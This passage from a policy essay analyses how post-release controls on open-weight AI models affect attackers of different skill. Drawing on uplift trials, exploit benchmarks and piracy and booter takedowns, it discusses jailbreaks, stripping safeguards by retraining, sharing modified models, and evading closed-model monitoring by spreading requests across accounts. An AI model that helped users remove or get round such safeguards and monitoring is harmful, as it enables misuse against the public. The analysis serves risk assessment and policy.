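| Casual and skilled | 20 | 10 | 15 | None, goes ahead anyway |
| Casual and unskilled | 20 | 1,900 | 2,200 | None, would not have tried |
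| Determined and skilled | 2,000 | 10 | 15 | None, goes ahead anyway |
| Determined and unskilled | 2,000 | 1,900 | 2,200 | Stops |

The control stops only the determined but unskilled person, who would spend a hundred times as long on the project as the casual but skilled person who carries on. The person it stops is the marginal determined attacker, who is strongly motivated but only just able. The numbers were chosen to put this person just below the limit, and nobody knows how many such people there are, but the example shows that a control can stop people who are serious.

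Unlike the hobbyist, a marginal determined attacker may not give up for good. They can study, recruit someone with the right skills, or wait for someone to publish an easier tool. Another AI model might also greatly reduce the 300 hours of learning. In such cases the control only delays the attack. A delay can still be useful, because a longer project gives the police more time to notice it and accomplices more time to fall out.

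Developers often do not specify which of these attackers they are worried about. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, found that pre-release work on misuse risks routinely leaves its assumptions about attackers unstated or inconsistent. It proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon.

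These attributes mostly describe ability. A long time horizon may suggest determination, but it may also just mean that a group has steady funding. Focusing on ability is reasonable when testing what a model could help someone do. Predicting the effect of a post-release control also requires an estimate of motivation, because two groups with the same skills and budget may respond very differently to having to do an extra month of work.

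### The marginal attacker and marginal risk

People debating open-weight models also use "marginal" in a different sense. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines the marginal risk of open models as the extra risk of intentional misuse that they create beyond closed models or older technology, such as web search. A marginal attacker, by contrast, is a person whom a small increase in effort, expense or risk would stop.

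Suppose ten similar open-weight models are already available and 500 people misuse them successfully. A developer releases an eleventh model that is no better than the others, and the number stays at 500, so the release has no marginal risk. But 200 of the 500 may be marginal attackers, who would give up if misuse took another day's work. A control on the eleventh model alone would not stop them, since they could use one of the other ten, but a rule that covered all eleven might. Low marginal risk is therefore a reason not to withhold one particular model, but we can infer little from it about the value of controls that apply to every model.

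Small marginal risks can also accumulate, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns. If ten successive releases each raised the risk by 5% over the previous level, the total would rise by about 63%, although no single release would look important.

Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven studies of misuse and found that six left out or only partly completed some step of the comparison. In one of two preliminary assessments of their own, they considered the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, partly because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use AI too. They made that assessment in early 2024, well before open-weight models could write working exploits, and expected such assessments to change as models improved.

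Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexual images made without consent. People could adapt open image models to depict a specific person, and others could use the adapted models without much skill. Kapoor and colleagues thought it was generally infeasible to stop the spread of the underlying models, many of which could run on a phone or laptop. But they considered a crackdown on models made specifically for such images feasible and warranted. A crackdown would help only if some users would not adapt a model themselves, so the recommendation depends on there being marginal attackers.

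### Summed harm and single-success harm

The number of attackers a control stops does not by itself determine how much harm it prevents. Suppose 10,000 opportunists each do 1 unit of harm and 100 skilled attackers each do 5 units. A control stops 60% of the opportunists and none of the skilled attackers.

If the harms add up, the total is

H = a × n + b × m

Here n is the number of opportunists, a is the harm each one does, m is the number of skilled attackers, and b is the harm each of them does.

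Before: 1 × 10,000 + 5 × 100 = 10,500

After: 1 × 4,000 + 5 × 100 = 4,500

Total harm falls by 57%, even though every skilled attacker still succeeds.

Now suppose that what matters is whether anyone causes a catastrophe. Each opportunist has a one-in-a-million chance of causing it, and each skilled attacker has a one-in-a-thousand chance. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 minus the chance that everyone fails:

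P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ × (1 − r)ᵐ

In this formula, p is an opportunist's chance of success and r is a skilled attacker's.

Before: 1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ × 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10.4%

After: 1 − 0.999999⁴⁰⁰⁰ × 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.9%

The control still stops 6,000 people, but the risk falls by only about a twentieth. Stopping ten of the skilled attackers instead would reduce the risk further, to 9.5%. If the harms added up, stopping those ten would remove only 50 units out of 10,500.

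To estimate roughly what proportion of the total harm or risk a control removes, multiply the share of a group it stops by that group's share of the total. Here the control stops 60% of the opportunists. They cause 95% of the summed harm, so it removes about 57% of that harm. They account for only about 9% of the catastrophe risk, so it removes a little over 5% of that risk.

The results therefore depend on the numbers as well as on whether harm adds up. The table changes one assumption in each calculation.

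| Assumption | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Summed harm, 5 units per skilled attacker | 10,500 | 4,500 | 57% |
| Summed harm, 500 units per skilled attacker | 60,000 | 54,000 | 10% |
| Single success, one in a million per opportunist | 10.4% | 9.9% | 5% |
| Single success, one in 100,000 per opportunist | 18.1% | 13.1% | 28% |

A control on opportunists achieves little if a few experts do most of the damage, even when harm adds up. It becomes much more useful if opportunists have a better chance of causing a catastrophe, but the remaining risk is then 13.1%, which is higher than the 10.4% risk without any control in the original example.

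### Image abuse and fraud

The harm from image abuse is mostly the sum of harms to individual people. Preventing half of the sets of fake sexual images would therefore spare many people, even if the other half still appeared. The number of images can be very large. Kapoor and colleagues describe a Telegram bot, built with techniques older than today's image models, that people used to make more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.

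If a skilled person adapts a model and publishes it, thousands of others can use it. In the formula, b should then include some of the harm those users do, as well as the harm from the images the skilled person makes. Stopping one uploader could therefore matter more than stopping hundreds of downloaders, and a hub can do that by deleting the model early.

A lower total helps a victim less when the abuser is persistent. A skilled former partner who wants to humiliate one particular person may get around every control. The existence reading correctly describes that victim's situation, even if a control spares thousands of others.

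Fraud also adds up, but the work is less evenly spread across the steps. People who attack in bulk for money have to make a profit on average, and Herley points out that the average has to include failed attempts and the cost of turning access into money. This last step is often the hardest because banks can reverse most transfers, so a password thief usually needs an accomplice to pass the money on in a form the bank can't recover. A network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million.

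Controls that add a small cost to each attempt can therefore make a fraud unprofitable even if it remains possible. A one-time cost is much less effective. If a modified model costs an extra $800 to obtain, that adds $40 per target for someone with 20 targets, but less than a tenth of a cent per target for an operation with a million. A hosting provider that keeps closing accounts imposes a repeated cost, so it should be a greater obstacle to a large operation that rents its model. An operation big enough to buy its own hardware avoids that cost.

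AI may also weaken the constraints that Herley described. In the scam that promises a share of a fortune, sending the first email to millions of people takes little effort, but winning over those who reply takes hours of manual work. A model that can carry on these conversations removes much of the work that each additional victim requires. If big operations benefit most from this, fraud will become more like the second row of the table, where a control on opportunists prevents only a tenth of the harm.

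### Mass-casualty weapons

The existence reading carries more weight when one successful attack could kill thousands of people. Herley accepts that Alice cannot neglect any defence if what she protects is infinitely valuable. Real targets have finite value, but a large enough loss can still justify worrying about a very small number of attackers. *You can't patch yesterday's AI* (Mcmurchie, 2026), a short post on the forum LessWrong, makes this kind of argument, saying that safety improvements in newer models may not undo the spread of dangerous capabilities in older ones, some of which could be just as deadly in 2035.

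For biological weapons, it matters whether the main danger is a few capable groups or many weak ones. *Who Should We Fear More*, a paper in *Health Security*, models an attack as a chain of steps that an actor must complete. Weak actors greatly outnumber powerful ones, but in the model, a powerful actor would probably be responsible if an attack occurred. As the number of steps falls, weaker actors can quickly become the more likely source.

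A simplified example shows why. Suppose there are 100 weak actors for each strong one, and that a weak actor has a 50% chance of completing any step while a strong one has a 90% chance. With ten steps, a weak actor's chance of completing them all is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, and a strong actor's is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The 100 weak actors would together average about 0.1 successes, compared with 0.35 for the strong one. With only two steps, they would average 25, compared with 0.81.

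*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that poorly resourced actors pose most of the risk. It attributes the rarity and limited effect of past bioterrorism mostly to the technology available, and predicts that many people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if it became easy enough. It therefore favours making weapons harder for such people to obtain, including by screening orders for synthetic DNA and improving safeguards on AI.

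These two views may be compatible. Powerful actors could be the main danger while an attack requires many difficult steps, and weaker actors could become the greater danger if AI made some of those steps easy. Post-release controls would then stop a larger share of likely attackers than they do now, but the total risk would also be higher, as in the last row of the earlier table.

*Who Should We Fear More* also finds that when some steps are harder than others, the hardest one most limits what actors can achieve. If someone already has enough information but can't do the laboratory work, a filter that withholds more information will make little difference, and restricting materials might do more.

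Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) considers whether society could wait for a small disaster and then act. Hacking does its damage gradually, and governments would probably ban open weights long before it brought down the internet. Bioterrorism would probably follow a similar pattern, the essay argues, since AI should make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. According to the essay, even two deaths in an AI-assisted anthrax attack would cause a panic. But it also gives a strong counterargument that bioterrorism is so rare and AI progress so fast that there might be no warning attack between those two points.

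Another problem with waiting is that a ban after the first attack could prevent more capable releases but would not remove copies of the model the attackers had used. This might be acceptable if that model could help with only small attacks. But if it could help with a large one, the ban would come too late to stop people who had a copy, and governments would have to rely on controlling materials or finding the attackers.

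### Closed models are breached too

On the existence reading, a control is useless whenever one attacker can beat it. Someone could object that the safeguards on closed models would then be useless too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that attackers still get round safeguards at a high rate, although developers have made progress. MacCarthy notes that retraining a closed model, which some developers allow through their own services, can also remove its safety features.

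Kapoor and colleagues also warn against assuming that a closed release is safe. The objection shows that a successful breach does not prove that a control has no value, and that the existence reading alone cannot show that open models are more dangerous than closed ones. One kind may still be harder to misuse than the other.

The usual reply is that the developer of a closed model can still respond to a breach. Transformer points out that patches force hackers to keep finding new techniques. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department had two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, withdrawn worldwide for 18 days, according to the R Street Institute. The institute criticises the decision for pushing users towards Chinese models. GLM-5.2 came out a day later with open weights, so nobody could have withdrawn it in the same way.

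In *The worst truism in information security*, Gaynor argues that monitoring reverses the old rule that defenders have to be perfect, because attackers must avoid every mistake that could reveal them, which takes more time and skill. Even AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, which argues for open release, accepts that restricted access and filters at OpenAI and Anthropic measurably lower several kinds of risk.

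How much this helps depends on how long an attacker needs access. Suppose someone has found a way past a closed model's safeguards, and each harmful request has a 5% chance of leading the developer to close the account and fix the weakness. If the project needs 50 requests, the chance of finishing before this happens is

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 7.7%

If it needs only one request, the chance is 95%. Monitoring therefore hinders a long project more than a single request. Many weapons projects would probably be long, because practical problems keep coming up. However, an attacker might spread the questions over several accounts or services. Someone running the weights on their own machine can ask all 50 questions without this risk.

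A developer could also lose the ability to respond if someone stole its model's weights, because the thief could run the model privately, like the holder of an open-weight model. The stolen model might also be more capable than open-weight ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, but considers it doubtful that AI data centres could withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

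Attackers who lose access to a closed model can also switch to an open one. If the open model is good enough for their purpose, they lose only the time and money needed to switch. A ban from a closed model is therefore most useful against people who need something open models can't yet do, or who couldn't run an open model themselves.

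## How the answer changes with an attacker's skill and resources

Someone who has lost access to a closed model can switch to an open-weight one, but what they gain depends on their skills and budget. Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four tiers.

- **Ordinary users** don't change the weights. They use standard software to run models, and rely on jailbreaks and other bypass tools that someone else has published.
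- **Skilled developers** can retrain or edit a model with public tools on a single server.
- **Professional teams** can retrain a whole model and build agents, which are systems that let a model plan and carry out a task by itself.
- **Well-resourced actors** have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to those of a company that develops models.

The framework uses these tiers to help decide which models are safe to publish. Publishing the weights gives the model to attackers in all four tiers. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to judge an open model by what a well-resourced actor could get out of it, and suggest that the limit on dangerous capabilities may need to be lower than for a closed model.

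The tiers also help show whom post-release controls affect. The table covers someone who wants to misuse a model and doesn't yet have a copy. The ratings are judgements, since nobody has measured these effects for each tier.

| Tier | Licence | Hub rules | Hosting provider | Companion classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Weak: few read the terms or expect a lawsuit | Strong: they need a ready-modified copy that is easy to find | Strong for large models, which they can't run at home | Moderate: they can't remove it from someone else's app, but a published jailbreak may get past it |
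| Skilled developers | Moderate: some have a job or business to lose | Weak: they can modify an official copy themselves | Moderate: they can rent processors instead, but this leaves an account and a payment record | None: they run the model themselves and can leave it out |
| Professional teams | Strong on a registered firm, none on a criminal gang | Very weak: they can store and share copies privately | Weak: they can spread the work over several accounts or buy hardware | None: they can leave it out of any system they build |
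| Well-resourced actors | Strong on a large company, none on a foreign military | None: one copy from anywhere is enough | None: they have their own hardware | None: they can train a model that never had one |

Hub rules and hosting policies lose their effect as an attacker's skill and resources grow. Licences don't follow this pattern, because their effect depends on how much an actor could lose, and a large company has more to lose than an anonymous teenager.

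The tiers mainly measure skill with AI models, which is different from skill at causing harm. A virologist who has never trained a model counts as an ordinary user, while a machine-learning engineer who has never worked in a laboratory may be a skilled developer. Whether a model makes either of them dangerous depends on how much of the missing skill it can supply.

### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could use language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance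 on five tasks resembling the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

The models ran without safety classifiers, so the AI group had something close to an open-weight model without safeguards, although the models may still have refused some requests.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, though this difference could be due to chance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across the four main laboratory tasks, more people reached the step with AI than without it. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

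The trial can't rule out a useful amount of help from AI. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Still, the results make a very large effect unlikely for the models of mid-2025. A real project would also have been harder than the trial, because the participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one process.

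Novices gained much more from language models when the work was on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices difficult written questions and programming tasks. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with language models also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken, though the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The study was only partly randomised, because ten participants alternated between working with and without AI.

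Zhang and colleagues found that the models alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices weren't using the models' full capabilities. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

The results may differ because laboratory work depends on skill that text can't easily convey. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) write in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that the main barrier for an untrained person is often skill rather than knowledge. Participants in both groups of the Boston trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which fits this view.

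Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. According to Rodriguez, Mak and Admans in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, RAND (a research organisation) and SecureBio (a biosecurity group) analysed the trial's transcripts and found that the models were frequently wrong, and that models from 2026 give more accurate advice.

If a lack of practical skill was the main barrier for beginners in the 2025 trial, better models would help them only a little, unless the models also got better at teaching that skill. If the main barrier was bad advice, a similar trial with current models might have a very different result. More accurate answers don't prove that beginners would succeed, but they make the trial a poor guide to what an ordinary user could do with today's best open-weight models.

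### Novices and cyberattacks

A trial of cyberattacks commissioned by AISI, described in RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, at first gave a similar result. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, about half of whom had access to AI tools, attempted security challenges such as finding and exploiting software flaws. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benefit from AI was not statistically significant, and that people almost never solved the harder challenges even with its help.

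Sperisen and colleagues then compared human performance with that of AI agents. They concluded that AI as of April 2026 had made offensive cyber capabilities much more widely available than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. Participants in the earlier trial had to ask the right questions, recognise wrong answers and carry out the next step themselves. An agent can do much of this for the user, so a beginner's lack of skill matters less.

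This shift may come sooner in hacking than in biology, because an agent can carry out an entire cyberattack from a computer, while a biological attack still requires someone to do the laboratory work. Automated laboratories could narrow that difference.

AI can help skilled people more than unskilled ones. Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that didn't in a three-day hacking competition. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports large productivity gains for experienced groups and weaker results for less skilled ones. The company didn't assign AI to teams at random, so the teams that used it may have differed in other ways.

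Criminals had also gained less than one might expect from these capabilities. University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* describes a peer-reviewed study that found them experimenting with AI but getting little real benefit from it. In June 2026, Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint said in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* that many of the AI-written exploits and malware found in real attacks weren't very good. He thought criminals' skill at using AI had not caught up with their desire to use it. Both accounts predate GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August.

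### Skilled attackers and recent open-weight models

Skilled attackers can direct a model, notice its mistakes and finish tasks it can't complete. So an open-weight model's raw ability is a better guide to how useful it is to them than to how useful it is to beginners. The evidence on this is mostly about hacking.

AISI estimates how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding an older closed model that performs about as well and comparing the release dates. It gave models 70 short security tasks, some suitable for someone with a general technical background and others hard enough to need an expert. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

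On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 was closer to Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. One simulated a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI therefore put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so real attacks on well-protected networks would be harder. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models.

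CAISI also judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to Opus 4.6's. One of its tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets the flawed software and the fix, then tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. The score is the percentage of milestones the model reaches, from triggering a crash to running its own code. CAISI later ran ExploitBench on Kimi K3, another open-weight model. CTF-Archive is a set of difficult hacking puzzles.

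| Model | Weights | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32% | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2% | 65.6% |

CAISI tested the closed models without their outer safeguards, so an ordinary customer might not get the same results. In mid-2026, a skilled attacker could choose a stronger closed model, whose developer might notice the attack, or a weaker open-weight model that nobody else could monitor. As open-weight models catch up, attackers lose less capability by working in private.

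In the September 2026 study by Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, building complete exploits in 12% of its attempts. *Open weights, no brakes*, a blog post about the study (Vonk, 2026), gives the counts as 50 successes in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3 and 56 for Mythos Preview. On a second test, which required taking control of other open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview on 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 succeeded on none.

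About four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, an open-weight model nearly matched it on these tests. AISI had warned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. Other groups have also found GLM-5.3 highly capable. In tests by the security firm Irregular, it completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

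Tests on flaws that developers have already fixed can still be relevant to real attacks, because a developer often publishes a fix before most users receive it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested GLM-5.3 on fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. Using about $1,000 of computing, the model worked out what the fixes repaired and built an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who opened a web page.

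Results like these have superseded OpenAI's 2025 worst-case study of gpt-oss, which is now mainly useful as an example of how to test a model before release.

The delay between closed and open models also gives defenders time to prepare, but it is only a few months, so they have to work quickly. According to Fasano and colleagues, trusted organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Once people install a fix, it works against all four tiers, whether or not an attacker obeys any rule.

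### The best-resourced attackers

A well-resourced actor can get past nearly every post-release control, but may also need an open-weight model the least. How much someone gains from a model depends on what they could do without it. A state intelligence service can hire experts, train its own model or use closed models through front companies. If GLM-5.3 lets the service's staff finish a ten-day job in nine, the gain is one day. A beginner who could do the job only with the model gains much more.

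The evidence for this pattern is mixed. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimated how much AI increases the risk from attackers of different abilities, using judgements from human experts and language models that simulated experts. The largest increase was in a phishing scenario with the least capable type of attacker. Otherwise, the increase in risk had no clear link to the attacker's ability.

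A powerful group might still gain a lot from a released model. It may have money and hackers but no AI developer to rely on, as is true of most countries. It may also value secrecy, because the developer of a closed model could discover the group's front company and learn what its staff had asked. Even in China, which has a large AI industry, military researchers built ChatBIT on Llama.

The number of skilled staff also limits what a state can do. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, expects states to use open-weight models to support their human operators and attack at a faster pace. A state with 50 expert hackers might be unable to hire 500 more, whatever its budget, but it could run 500 copies of an agent. The total effect might be large even if the saving on each attack is small.

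### Aum Shinrikyo

A group can also be rich and determined but lack the skill its plan requires. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, had thousands of members and assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars by the early 1990s. It recruited science graduates, built laboratories and spent several years trying to make biological weapons. In 1990 its members tried to spread botulinum toxin, and in 1993 they released anthrax bacteria from a building in Tokyo. Neither is known to have killed anyone. Later genetic analysis showed that the anthrax matched a strain used in animal vaccines, which is normally harmless to people.

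Aum failed with biological weapons but had more success with chemical ones. It made the nerve agent sarin and used it in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing about 20 people. Blocking its access to one kind of weapon might therefore only have pushed the group towards another.

No post-release control would have seriously hindered a group like Aum. It could have bought the hardware for a large model, and it even ran a business that sold computers. It would have had no reason to respect a licence or leave a classifier running. The difficulty of the work protected people from its biological programme.

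How much a capable model would have helped Aum depends on what went wrong. Good advice might have prevented a basic mistake, but members would still have needed practical laboratory skill, and the Boston trial suggests that the models of 2025 did little to provide it. The main safeguards against AI misuse by an attacker like Aum are therefore those applied before release, such as keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data, and controls outside AI, such as those on biological materials.

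Aum was also a visible group that owned property, had a public leader and was under police investigation before the subway attack. The police could have stopped it even with no limits on what it knew, but they acted too late.

### One skilled person can supply thousands

The table covers each tier separately, but a skilled person can strip a model's safeguards once and share the result with everyone else. Tse and colleagues consider this interaction between tiers more important than any single tier.

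The decision rule counts the cost of the easiest method, so if people can get a modified model from someone else, the cost to each of them is

c = min(m, f + r)

Here m is the attacker's cost of modifying the model, f is the cost of finding an already modified copy, and r is the price of that copy. Suppose a beginner would need $5,000 worth of time and computing to modify a model but can find a free modified copy in ten minutes. A safeguard that doubled m to $10,000 would make no difference to the beginner, because c depends on the ten-minute search.

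The person who removes a model's safeguards may not need to spend much either. Vonk puts the cost for GLM-5.3 at about $1,200, which is 12 cents per person if 10,000 people use the modified model.

It is very difficult to prevent the first modified copy. Suppose 1,000 people have the skill to make one, and each has a 1% chance of doing so and publishing it. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does is

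1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996%

Even if a licence or the threat of punishment cut each person's chance of publishing a copy to 0.1%, there would still be a 63% chance that someone published one. A control on who possesses the weights therefore has to stop almost everyone who could modify them. A control on distribution can be useful even after it fails to stop the first person, because it can reduce how many others get the copy from them.

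### Free copies and paid services

Modified models reach unskilled users mainly as free downloads or through services that criminals sell. When a hub deletes a free copy, f rises, because these users may then have to find a private group, persuade its members to let them in, and trust that the file contains no malware.

When a seller runs the model as a paid service, customers don't need suitable hardware or the skill to modify the model themselves. De Gregorio points out that criminals were already selling ready-made phishing kits and access to ransomware platforms, and that these had let less sophisticated groups carry out serious attacks. An AI seller can supply all its customers with one model stripped of its controls, and upgrade whenever a better open-weight model appears.

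Open-weight models may also reduce demand for such services. Roye Bass, an analyst at the security firm Halcyon, told Axios that criminals who used to buy malicious models or stolen access to commercial ones could now make their own model from GLM-5.2. This probably matters most to skilled developers, since GLM-5.2 is too large for most personal computers.

The chance of identification, q, is higher for someone who runs a paid service than for someone who downloads a model and uses it alone. The seller has to advertise, collect money and keep machines running, so investigators can pose as customers, follow payments or ask the company that rents out the machines to close the account. Closing a service affects all its customers at once, although a rival may replace it.

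Developers can help trace what happens to their models. Tse and colleagues describe methods for identifying the original behind a modified model, and for marking weights so that copies remain identifiable after changes. People can defeat both with some effort, but an uploader who doesn't try may be easier to identify.

The harm from sharing a model also depends on what else the user needs. An image model does nearly all the work of making a fake picture, so anyone who receives the model gains almost the entire ability. Hacking agents are also coming to do more of the work themselves. In biology, the recipient still needs equipment, materials and practical skill. Participants in the Boston trial had capable models with no classifiers, and most of them still failed. The objection that one skilled person can supply thousands is therefore most serious for image abuse and increasingly serious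 for hacking. It will become stronger in biology if newer models prove better at guiding beginners.

### What large models' hardware needs change

A shared model file is useful only to people who can run it. Someone with an ordinary laptop can use a small modified model immediately, but GLM-5.2 would fill most of the memory of a server with eight H200 processors, and the processors alone would cost about $256,000. Tse and colleagues describe this tier as people with a single server, which covers both a hobbyist with a gaming computer and a researcher whose employer owns a very expensive machine.

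Ordinary users have to run the largest models on someone else's hardware, so hosting providers matter more for these models than for small ones. Deleting a modified copy from a hub matters less to people who couldn't have run it, but it may still hinder those who planned to run it on a rented machine.

Hardware costs also favour services with many customers. The processors needed to run GLM-5.3 cost $96,000, which is too much for most individuals but only $192 per customer for a service with 500 of them. High hardware costs may shift misuse from many private users to a few sellers. That would give the police fewer and more visible targets, but wouldn't necessarily reduce the amount of misuse.

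The protection from hardware costs shrinks as developers fit more ability into smaller models. People can also compress a model by storing each parameter less precisely, usually with some loss of quality. At half a byte per parameter, with the same 20% allowance for running it, GLM-5.3 would need

320 GB × 0.5 × 1.2 = 192 GB

Two H200s could hold this for about $64,000, compared with $96,000 for the version that uses one byte per parameter. If a later model with GLM-5.3's hacking ability ran on a laptop, ordinary users could run it without a hosting provider, and the hub would be the main place where a control could still affect them.

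## Evidence on barriers that determined people can get round

Governments often put up barriers that a determined person can get past, and in a few fields researchers have measured the effects. The most useful data come from film piracy, services that sell cyberattacks, overdoses of a common painkiller, and the supply of methamphetamine. Some of these barriers seem to have worked for years, while others made no difference after a few weeks.

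### Blocking one route or many

In 2012 British courts ordered six internet providers, which together had 98% of the market, to block The Pirate Bay, then the country's most popular piracy site. Later orders covered 19 more video piracy sites in November 2013 and another 53 in November 2014. The pirated films stayed online, and people could still reach a blocked site through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country.

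The blocks applied to nearly everyone at once, so there was no unaffected group to use as a comparison. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) compared people who had often used the blocked sites with people who rarely had. If a block changes behaviour, it should change the heavy users' behaviour more. The study used seven months of browsing records from 24,620 people for the 2014 block, and monthly averages for ten groups of users for the earlier blocks.

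| | One site (2012) | 19 sites (2013) | 53 sites (2014) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to blocked sites | Fell 80–95% | Fell 80–90% | Fell 88% |
| Visits to other piracy sites | Rose for torrent sites | Fell for cyberlockers, but not for torrent sites | Fell |
| Visits to VPN sites | Rose | Rose | No clear change |
| Use of paid streaming by people who had used the blocked sites | No lasting change | Rose 8% | Rose 7–12% |

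Torrent sites help people download files from each other, while cyberlockers store the files themselves.

After the 2012 block, average visits to other torrent sites rose from 80 to 103 a month in the group that had used The Pirate Bay most. Visits also rose in the next heaviest group, but fell in the other eight. In 2014, even the heaviest users went to the remaining piracy sites much less. Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway, because visits were already declining before the block. Danaher and colleagues make no claim about the size of the fall.

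They think the broader blocks worked by making piracy more trouble. Someone who loses one site probably knows another, but after losing dozens may have to find an unfamiliar one, learn to use it and risk downloading malware. The 2013 results support this explanation. Some of the blocked sites had linked to files on cyberlockers, and visits to cyberlockers fell while visits to torrent sites did not. If people had stopped because they feared the law, they would presumably have avoided torrent sites too.

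Removing the files themselves can also work. Danaher and colleagues cite research finding that the closure of Megaupload, a file-hosting site with over 25 petabytes of mostly pirated material, raised digital revenue from Hollywood films by 6.5% to 8.5%. But after the closure of Kino.to, a popular German site that only listed links, new link sites appeared and paid viewing did not rise.

The British study followed users for only three months after each block, so people may later have found other sites they trusted. The film industry's trade association also helps fund the research programme that produced the study, but had no control over the work.

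Police operations against booters allow a similar comparison. These services typically charge $10 to $20 a month to flood a website or a gamer's home connection with traffic until it fails. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues used decoy servers to count such attacks. They estimated how many to expect each week between June 2016 and April 2019, given the trend and the season, and looked for periods with far fewer.

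In April 2018 police closed Webstresser, the largest booter at the time, and attacks fell about 21% below the expected level for three weeks. That December the FBI seized 15 website addresses and arrested three operators, and attacks stayed about 32% down for ten weeks. In October 2016 HackForums, a large hacking forum, had closed the section where booters advertised and customers compared them. That closure mainly made booters harder to find, and it was followed by the longest drop in attacks, about 30% for 13 weeks.

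These figures are less certain than they look, because Collier and colleagues first found the drops in the data and then matched them to events. HackForums closed the section a week after a huge attack on the internet company Dyn, and the attention from that attack may also have made some people more cautious.

### How quickly suppliers come back

Police tried again on a larger scale in December 2022, when they seized the websites of 48 booters, about half of those operating. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) combined four sets of attack data with records of visits to the seized addresses. They found that 25 of the 48 services returned, half of them within 19 hours. The new addresses attracted 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones, but attacks, which had fallen by 20–40%, still recovered within about six weeks.

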